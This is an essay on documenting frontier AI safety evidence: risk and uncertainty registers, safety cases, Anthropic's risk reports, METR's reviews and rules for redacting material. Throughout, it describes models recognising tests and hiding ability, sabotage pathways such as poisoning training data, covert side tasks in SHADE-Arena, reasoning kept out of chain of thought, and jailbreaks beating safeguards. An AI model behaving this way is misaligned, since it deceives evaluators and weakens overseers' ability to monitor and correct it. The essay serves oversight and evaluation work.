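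The catalogue had more than 700 risks when it launched. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the most thorough existing framework had missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. By the end of 2025 the catalogue had over 1,700 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool the team has since released for exploring its data on risks, real incidents and governance documents.

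A catalogue covers AI in general and lacks the evidence, safeguards and owner that a register gives for a particular model. It can still help a developer find missing rows. Model A's developer could go through all 23 subdomains and either add a row or write down why the subdomain doesn't apply. But a long list can also give a false sense of completeness, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, citing Koessler and Schuett. Databases of past incidents have a similar weakness because they depend largely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over the most likely or most severe ones.

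It is unclear whether any leading AI developer keeps a full register, with an owner and a status for every risk. Companies may well have one that they don't publish. Anthropic has published a list of ways a model could carry out sabotage, which resembles part of a register but covers only one kind of risk. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which suggests that complete registers are uncommon.

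### Uncertainty registers

A risk register lists what could go wrong, while an uncertainty register lists what the developer doesn't know. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes an uncertainty register as part of a code for safety research, with the strictest rules for claims used to justify releasing a model. The register lists assumptions, known unknowns and ways the conclusion could fail. Researchers would also state the residual risk and the findings that would prove the conclusion wrong. They would update the register as evidence arrives and include a summary of it in the material for public release.

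For BIO-01, the entries might look like this:

| Type | Entry (all details invented) | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A model scoring below 50% could not give a novice substantial help | Test weaker models in the novice trial |
| Known unknown | Whether good written advice leads to success in the laboratory | Compare novices with and without Model A |
| Possible failure | Model A recognised the test and hid some of its ability | Fine-tune the model on similar questions and test it again |
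| Possible failure | A jailbreak spreads online, and far more than half the groups get past the safeguards | Monitor for new jailbreaks and repeat the red-teaming |

Keeping this list separate is useful because one unknown can affect many risks. If Model A hid its ability in the biology test, it may have done the same in the cyberattack test, where its low score led the developer to rule out the danger. A note about hidden ability that appeared only in the BIO-01 row would not prompt anyone to reopen the cyberattack row.

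Navaie scored eight influential papers on AI alignment against the code, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and all eight got zero for uncertainty accounting. This result is weaker than it sounds because Navaie did not choose the papers at random, a second person checked only three of them, and all eight came out years before the proposal. In a separate pilot, nine of ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks in ordinary prose.

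A register is easier to follow up than a paragraph of limitations because each unknown has its own entry, so a reader can check later whether anyone resolved it. A developer could still fill the register with trivial doubts. Navaie treats a register that lists no possible failures as a warning sign, but only a reader who knows the subject can recognise one that leaves out the important failures.

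## Should the record argue for its conclusion?

Model A's risk register lists evidence for and against each risk, but a reader still can't tell whether that evidence justifies releasing the model. One view is that the reader should make this judgement, so the developer should only publish its results and describe how it got them. The other view is that the developer should have to argue from the evidence to its conclusion, as companies do in nuclear power and aviation, so that others can challenge the argument.

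A plain list of results lets a regulator and a hospital that wants to buy access to the model apply their own standards to the same scores. If biologists later decide that the danger starts at 40% instead of 50%, anyone can compare Model A's 62% with the new figure. Scores are also harder to slant than an argument, and the developer has a commercial reason to reach a reassuring conclusion. The Evaluation Cards website takes this approach.

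Scores are rarely enough to determine whether a model is safe. A reader who saw only the scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably have concluded that it had crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it had not. If the record had given only Anthropic's conclusion, readers would have had no way to challenge it.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, companies that run nuclear power stations and the people responsible for military aircraft have to write one. The burden of proof is on them, so a gap in the argument counts against them even if nobody can show that the system is dangerous.

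Model A's developer could write this small safety case for its cyberattack threshold:

| Part | What it contains | Model A's entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants to establish | Model A can't break into a well-protected company network without human help |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | A model with this ability would succeed in at least 35% of the simulated attacks, and Model A succeeded in far fewer |
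| Evidence | The results | 3 of 40 attacks succeeded, or 7.5% (3% to 20%); the rule-out line was 25% |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to work | The simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones; Model A did not hide its ability |
| Counter-evidence | Findings that point the other way | Model A did break into three networks; in another test it sometimes wrote that it might be in a test |

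The claim doesn't cover a skilled hacker who uses Model A as an assistant, so the developer would need a separate argument for that case.

Stating the assumptions helps critics see what to check. A critic who saw only the 7.5% success rate might never ask what the simulated networks were like. Suppose that 5 of the 40 networks were copies of real ones and the other 35 were unusually hard puzzles. If all three successes were on the copies, Model A's success rate on realistic networks would be 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88%. Because that interval extends above the 25% line, the developer would have to change its verdict to "not ruled out".

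A list of results can also include unfavourable findings, but in a safety case the developer has to respond to them. Here the developer would need to explain why three successful break-ins are compatible with the claim.

### What Anthropic requires of a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires something close to a safety case. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, a risk report must contain:

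- the catastrophic threats that the company assesses, and how it chose them
- evidence on what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place, with a discussion of how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat, and an overall assessment
- an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and why
- plans for tracking and reducing the risks
- a review of past decisions, including changes to safeguards, new models that staff began using between reports, and missed safety goals.

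Anthropic must state the remaining risk in absolute terms, so it can't reduce the figure by pointing out that competitors' models are just as dangerous. If every developer reasoned that way, each could call its own contribution small while the total risk kept growing. Anthropic may still use the comparison to justify going ahead when the risk across the industry is high, but the report must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision.

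The judgement about benefits is probably the hardest item to check. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps Anthropic in a position to do various beneficial things. The case for those benefits takes up about four pages, and the final judgement takes up less than one. Still, a list of test results would have no place for this judgement, although the decision to release a model depends on it.

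### Listing the claims

A claim inventory is less demanding than a full safety case. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from claims that a model is safe enough to release or below a threshold. For each claim of the second kind, the submitted paper would state its scope, the material needed to check it, who may see that material, and any uncertainty, for instance because the tested version differs from the released one.

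The material depends on the claim:

| Claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the scoring rules, the grading method and the model version |
| A red team found no help with weapons above the threshold | The red team's procedure, the scope of the test, and the threshold with the reason for it |
| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the assessment, the scoring criteria and the assessors' qualifications |

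Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that the claims with the most serious consequences usually come with the least supporting material. They propose that writers be required to weaken a claim if no outsider can review the evidence, even in confidence. The writers could still mention the result as context, but could not use it to say that a model is below a threshold.

The proposal covers only conference papers, but a model report could include an inventory too. Writing down the scope of each claim might have prevented a mistake in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that some passages referred to failures like those it had found in that model, not to all future alignment risks.

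However, an inventory doesn't show how the claims depend on one another, so a reader who rejects one claim can't tell which others lose their support.

### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are a good test of whether a written argument helps a critic. Anthropic first tried the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models from that summer and was published with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

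Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in 2026. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made four general claims about the model, then argued that each of eight pathways to catastrophe added little risk.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* graded these claims on the information provided, the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. The information was "sufficient" for all four claims and all eight pathways. The other grades varied:

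| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities, together with the safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |
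| Five of the pathways add little risk | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The other three pathways add little risk | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |

"Sufficient" information means Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, not that the evidence was strong. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. METR did not use its "critical" grade, which was for issues serious enough to make it disagree with that conclusion.

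The three weaker pathways were holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. Anthropic's argument for all three relied on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal dangerous goals. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 may have recognised that some of the tests were artificial, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The three seemingly separate reassurances therefore depended partly on one uncertain claim. A reader would struggle to find this weakness in a list of scores, because it lies in how Anthropic used the results.

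METR also noticed that Anthropic's 2026 report left out an assumption stated in its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if that assumption were false.

Objections this specific are easy to act on. METR first reviewed a February draft and asked more than two dozen questions about it. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

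METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

### METR's review of the section on automated research

The same problem was more serious in May 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The section covered the danger that AI could automate research and speed up progress uncontrollably. Its argument had roughly four steps:

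1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. The first step in Anthropic's argument was weak. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's own sets of research tasks, slightly above the rule-out line of 0.6. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

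Five of the 16 had first given answers that suggested a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, and four then gave reassuring answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question.

Correcting the count doesn't help much, because the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

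METR thought the third step was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it. METR's point about large speed-ups without full automation shows another gap, between the second and fourth steps.

Each step matters. If the first three were independent and each had, say, a 90% chance of being correct, there would be only a 73% chance that all three were correct. That would be a poor basis for calling the risk "very low", though it wouldn't make a catastrophe 27% likely, since the conclusion can be true even if the argument fails.

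METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. Anthropic may well have been right about Opus 4.6, but a developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether to release its next model.

These reviews are good evidence that an expert can find the weak step in a written argument, but weaker evidence that the argument needs a formal structure. Anthropic had numbered its claims about sabotage but had not marked the main claims in the section on automated research, so METR had to pick them out itself. It still found the gaps. METR learned about the missing answer only through private correspondence, so a better-organised public report would not have exposed that error unless Anthropic had also published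 the individual answers. No one gave a second group of reviewers the same evidence as a plain list, which would have been a fairer test of the two approaches.

### Confirmation bias

Someone who has to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. In a well-known example from aviation, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for decades.

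Anthropic's survey had some of the same weaknesses. The key question was in a table about abilities that the company didn't "expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Anthropic also followed up only with staff whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on these staff, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even polite follow-ups can correct only answers that overstate the risk if nobody who gave a reassuring answer is asked to reconsider.

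The survey would still have appeared as "0 of 16" in a plain list of results, because the bias was in how Anthropic collected the answers. But the duty to argue for safety can make such bias worse by giving staff a conclusion to aim for.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic promises in its policy to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. A developer should also state in advance what would count against its claim. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its view that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Model A's developer could decide before testing that any break-in on a copy of a real network would require it to re-examine its claim. It could also ask a separate team to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous.

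Recording counter-evidence is of little use if it never changes the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August 2026 report, thought the company conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. Anthropic did allow for some doubt, however, by raising its rating for misaligned models to "low" even though its claims about the eight pathways still supported "very low".

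### Deferring to a polished argument

A long, carefully numbered argument can also persuade people who can't check it. Mowshowitz challenged some of the logic using only the public text. For example, he rejected the claim that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough, because dealing with the threats a company has thought of is little evidence about the ones it hasn't. But he found many other claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. Most readers would be less persistent, and might take the structure as a sign of quality.

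Readers might also defer to the reviewer. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is an accurate summary of the May review, but it leaves out METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic also had the power to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews. It didn't, and the only change it obtained was a less revealing description of one minor issue, but METR wants to limit the company's control over future reviews to redactions.

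Readers can't count on an outside review either. Anthropic's policy guarantees one only if both the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions keep public readers from judging the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz it didn't for the August report.

These are reasons to publish the results alongside the argument, so that readers can reject the developer's reasoning and still use its evidence. The argument also needs to be short enough to check. Model A's developer could limit each safety case to a page, with links to the full test records, and print any unresolved objection beneath the claim it affects. Someone who read only the claim that Model A can't break into company networks would then also see, for example, a reviewer's doubt that the simulated networks were realistic.

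## Which material should be public, restricted or internal?

Links from a safety case to the full test records help only readers who can open those records. Model A's developer can't safely give everyone access, because the transcripts of its biology tests contain useful laboratory advice and its red team's notes explain how to get past the filters. It can instead sort the material into three access tiers. Anyone can read public material, only named regulators, auditors or reviewers can read restricted material, and internal material stays with the developer. If a document has both harmless and sensitive passages, the developer can redact the sensitive ones in the public version and keep them in a fuller version.

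### Reasons for withholding material

There are six main reasons to withhold part of a record, and each has a cost for the reader.

| Reason | What the developer might withhold | What the reader can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Detailed answers from a weapons test; working jailbreaks | Judge how dangerous the best answers were, or how hard the safeguards were to beat |
| Leaked test questions | Unpublished questions and the answer key | Find ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key |
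| Security | How the company monitors its systems, and where the gaps are | Tell whether the protections would stop a thief |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and the amount of computing power | Judge whether evidence about an older model applies to the new one |
| Privacy | Names of testers and trial participants | Check the testers' backgrounds independently |
| Law | Classified or export-controlled material, or information under contract | Learn what the evidence was, in some cases even in outline |

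The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak, but not to withhold the number of jailbreaks the red team found. Navaie makes a similar distinction using the example of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the developer benefits from the secrecy and is often the only one who knows what is in the withheld passage. Publishing a paragraph on training methods could help a competitor, embarrass the company or both. Legal reasons for withholding material can also be partly within the developer's control. Anthropic's policy includes contracts with other organisations among these reasons, and a company has some say in the confidentiality terms it signs.

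Some reasons for withholding material expire. Once Model A's developer retires its troubleshooting test, it no longer has to keep the answers out of future training data, but it may still have to withhold any questions that would help someone make a weapon.

### Attestations, tiers and ladders

When readers can't see the evidence, a third party they trust may be able to review it for them. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) accepts an attestation in place of details that are too sensitive to publish. An attestation is a signed statement in which the third party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and reports what it found.

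An attestation that says only "we reviewed the evidence" is of little use. For Model A's second troubleshooting test, a useful one might read as follows (all details invented):

> We read all 150 questions, the answer key and every transcript. We dispute the answers to two questions. Without those questions, the model scored 92 of 148, or 62%. We asked to rerun the test and the developer refused. Nothing we saw would change the verdict of "not ruled out".

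A reader learns from this what the reviewer saw, what it couldn't do and whether the hidden material matters.

STREAM is about what a developer discloses, whereas Vishwarupe and colleagues also limit what it may claim. Their proposal for papers at the NeurIPS conference has three tiers:

| Who can check the evidence | What the public receives | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | An ordinary scientific claim |
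| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A summary, the reasons for each redaction and the scope of the review | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Nobody outside the developer | The claim, and why even a confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

They illustrate the middle tier with an invented paper claiming that a model gives too little help with weapons to cross a threshold. The panel receives all 2,400 prompts, the grading instructions and access to the model. It then publishes a statement that the claim is adequately supported, with three caveats. The first is that the AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and the writers had not allowed for this in their result. The other two are that they had not tested the model as an agent or checked whether its behaviour changed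 when it recognised a test. Readers learn a lot about the test's weaknesses without seeing the prompts.

One objection to the rule for the last tier is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that it is informative if a company can't submit a claim even to confidential review. The reply is reasonable for a conference, where writers want the prestige of acceptance, but a developer that publishes its own model report doesn't need anyone's acceptance. A regulator or a large customer would have to insist on the rule for such reports.

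Capacity is another problem. The proposed panel would have five to seven members, spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper and review at most five papers per conference cycle in its pilot. A safety record with ten claims, each as hard to review as a paper, would take 400 to 600 hours to review, which would be hard to complete before a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a single expert review less hazardous material, such as a large set of ordinary test prompts.

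Navaie's disclosure ladder, from July 2026, has four levels. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, test procedure and results, along with any data they can legally share. At the second, they redact dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details and record why. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who try to reproduce the result or break the system. At the fourth, they announce immediately that the material exists but delay releasing it until the danger has fallen.

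The ladder comes with a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee, normally the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, has to record:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of the ladder applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

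If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the committee members, the kind of material, the level and the date for reconsideration. Outsiders can challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge must be new members.

This procedure addresses a gap in the NeurIPS proposal, which has no expiry date for secrecy. The NeurIPS proposal is clearer about the consequences of secrecy, because it states which conclusions the hidden evidence can support. Both schemes are still proposals, but a developer could combine them by giving every restricted item a review date and a limit on the claims that rely on it.

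An attestation is also more informative if readers know how much access the outside evaluator had. One proposal for outside evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, which might be enough for a minor update, evaluators can prompt the model and see its answers but receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they get partial access and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and receive comprehensive information.

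Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed four assurance levels for whole audits, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If each attestation included the audit's level, readers would be less likely to give a one-week review the same weight as a year of monitoring.

### Anthropic's rules for redactions

Anthropic already has rules of this kind for its risk reports. They are in version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. The process has five steps:

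1. Anthropic publishes a version of the report and discloses that each redaction exists. It aims to keep redactions to a minimum and to give a brief reason for each, though often only a very general one.
2. It gives the complete report to at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions.
3. It decides whether both conditions for compulsory outside review apply: a model past the automated-research threshold, and a "significantly redacted" report, whose conclusions public readers can't properly judge.
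4. If so, it chooses one or more reviewers, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.
5. The reviewers assess the redactions as well as the argument, without revealing what is underneath.

Reviewers have to describe the general nature and extent of the redactions and say whether the stated reasons for them are sound. They also have to say whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which they disagree with the report.

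Anthropic can withhold material from these reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because it's sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people also can't have close personal relationships with anyone there.

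Some of the rules are weaker than they appear. The policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting, but it allows others. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction but only aims to explain it. Review is compulsory only when both conditions apply, so Anthropic could heavily redact a report on a model that helps with biological weapons without needing a reviewer, as long as it judged that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold. It might also redact the passages supporting that judgement.

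There are two partial checks on this. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, and the Trust can request a review even when none is compulsory. The employees who read the complete report can object if the public version is misleading. They can report possible policy breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

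Fewer employees now have this role, however. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It said it made the change because some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. Two hundred readers is still a large group for sensitive information, but outsiders don't know how Anthropic chooses them or whether they include its main internal critics.

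Since July, the company may also give different sections to different reviewers, as long as someone sees each one. This lets a biologist review the biology, but reviewers who see only some sections could miss problems that run across them. METR, for example, found that three seemingly separate reassurances about sabotage relied on the same uncertain claim.

### Sorting Model A's record

Model A's developer could divide its material like this:

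| Material (all details invented) | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, threshold and rule-out line | Public | Readers can't interpret the score without them |
| Score, confidence interval, baseline and verdict | Public | A score doesn't teach anyone to make a weapon |
| One sample question, with dangerous details removed | Public | It shows what the test measures |
| The 150 questions and the answer key | Restricted | Publication could spoil the test, but reviewers need them to find errors |
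| Transcripts | Restricted | They contain useful laboratory advice, but reviewers need them to look for refusals, cheating and signs of test awareness |
| Number of attempts, tools and time limits | Public | They show how hard the testers tried |
| Prompts that drew out the best answers | Restricted | Users could copy them |
| Number and general type of successful jailbreaks | Public | They show how well the safeguards hold |
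| Instructions for those jailbreaks | Restricted | Anyone could use them until the developer fixes the flaws |
| Training methods and computing power | Restricted | Competitors could benefit, but reviewers need to know how far Model A differs from older models |
| Testers' qualifications and conflicts of interest | Public | Readers need them to judge the testers' independence |
| Names and contact details of people in the novice trial | Internal | They are private, and the result doesn't depend on them |
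| Risk estimates, with their ranges and assumptions | Public | Outsiders can challenge them without seeing the dangerous details |
| Passwords and encryption keys | Internal | They would help a thief, and auditors can test the security without keeping copies |
| Reviewers' attestations | Public | They are the reader's main evidence about the restricted material |

The internal tier holds only material that no safety claim depends on. If the developer moved the 40 simulated networks from its cyberattack test into that tier, outsiders could not discover that only five were copies of real networks. The developer should then no longer claim to have ruled out the danger.

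The public version should replace each restricted item with a short note. The note for the jailbreaks might read: "We have withheld instructions for three jailbreaks to prevent misuse. A government institute has seen them. We will reconsider when we have fixed all three." The developer should also mark each empty field as "withheld", "not recorded" or "not applicable".

### Behind the black bars

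METR has read the redacted text in two of Anthropic's reports, and both times it thought the redactions were mostly reasonable. The first was Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the sabotage report on that summer's models. Anthropic let METR, its internal review team and its technical staff more broadly read the redacted text, and asked METR and the internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

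The redactions in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report were fairly small. They covered how the company trains models and filters training data, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified on balance, because the details could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model and would add little to public understanding. METR also valued the marks at each redaction, which show readers that the company cut nothing else from the text.

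Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and that its conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. Its evidence included an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into training Opus 4. METR accepted that the figures should stay secret but recommended a public summary. The final report stated that METR had received an estimate, and it described some differences between the two Opus models.

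Readers relied on METR's word in place of the missing figures, which is how an attestation should work. However, METR could not directly verify the estimates, so it relied partly on Anthropic. An attestation should make such limits clear, as METR's did.

For its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting text. Either the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In March 2026, METR examined the five redactions:

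| Anthropic's label | Number | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 4 | Appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property |
| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate |

METR concluded that publishing any of the five hidden passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

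This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use those redactions to hide bad news about Opus 4.6. It is weak evidence about redactions in general, because both reports come from a company that volunteered for the scrutiny and knew METR would comment on its choices. A developer that shows its redacted text to no one has less reason to be careful about what it redacts.

### What the reports left out

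METR learned more from asking questions than from reading the redacted passages. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, private answers from Anthropic changed several of its criticisms:

- METR had a significant objection about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It reduced this to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its automated scan of the tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them, though staff had done a basic check of those.
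- METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. It dropped the point after Anthropic privately explained the cause.
- Anthropic's report treated Opus 4.6 as similar to Opus 4.5, which made the older model's good behaviour reassuring. After hearing how the scale and training had changed, METR thought the differences might be too large for strong reassurance.

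Anthropic also told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments it had reported for Opus 4.6 had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models. After learning of the problems, METR became slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

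Anthropic shared some information privately that appeared in neither the public report nor the unredacted one. No redaction marked the omission, so readers of either version would not have known about it. METR assessed all five redactions but did not review whether Anthropic should have included this information.

The pilot review contains an even clearer case, in which METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not given the model a reason to keep some of its thinking out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them, which makes monitoring the text less reliable. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure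 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic had not hidden this from METR, and apparently did not know about it until someone asked. Outsiders who check only whether each redaction is reasonable would miss such problems. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by also requiring compulsory reviewers to say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks.

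The checklist was useful but hard to verify. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. One interview is a weak test of about ten assumptions, but the method is good because it can expose mistaken answers as well as dishonest ones.

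A standard record could include the questions that reviewers ask. If an answer changes a reviewer's view of a claim, the developer should add that answer to the report or, if it is too sensitive, to the restricted version with a public note. For SHADE-Arena, one sentence about the flawed experiments would have been enough, and it probably would not have revealed anything sensitive.

### Silent exits

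Outside reviewers can also leave things out, because they depend on companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential information it could use.

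Unlike in earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. But the companies had two other powers:

- They could leave the project silently, for any reason, until they approved the use of their confidential information.
- They could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

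Because companies could leave without being named, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published group will look safer than the industry is. This makes the report less reliable as a picture of the whole industry, but it doesn't undermine what METR wrote about the four named companies.

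METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit, objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points. METR stands by its conclusions and states in its summary statement that no redacted information was important to them, except where the report notes otherwise.

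Such a statement is useful, but it combines many small judgements into one. METR could make it more informative by reporting how many redactions each company requested and how many METR contested, without revealing the redacted content. METR could also name the participants at the start so that no company could withdraw without the public knowing, although some companies might then refuse to join.

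### The incident missing from the August report

Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its August 2026 risk report. The omission became public through a review that The Next Web describes. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misaligned models misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review calling the section candid and largely faithful to the evidence.

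The review also contained criticisms, which Anthropic published. According to the review, the redacted incident was among the most informative about model alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Another criticism was that part of the section was too reassuring, because it didn't mention that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This omission also matters to readers, because a model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without being any safer.

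Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the one about reassurance would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway. The Next Web reports no specific reason for withholding the incident. Anthropic's usual grounds, such as misuse and trade secrets, might apply to the details, but they would have to be very broad to cover every fact about what happened.

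Claude's opinion is limited evidence that the incident was important. The review took less than half an hour, and Claude was assessing its developer's report on Claude models, a conflict of interest noted in the review. Still, Claude had access to internal records that few outsiders see, and Anthropic did not dispute the point. An outside reviewer could settle the matter by reading about the incident and stating whether it changes the risk assessment.

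Even a very short public entry would have helped. Anthropic could have given the month, the general type of behaviour, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, and whether it contributed to the decision to raise the risk rating.

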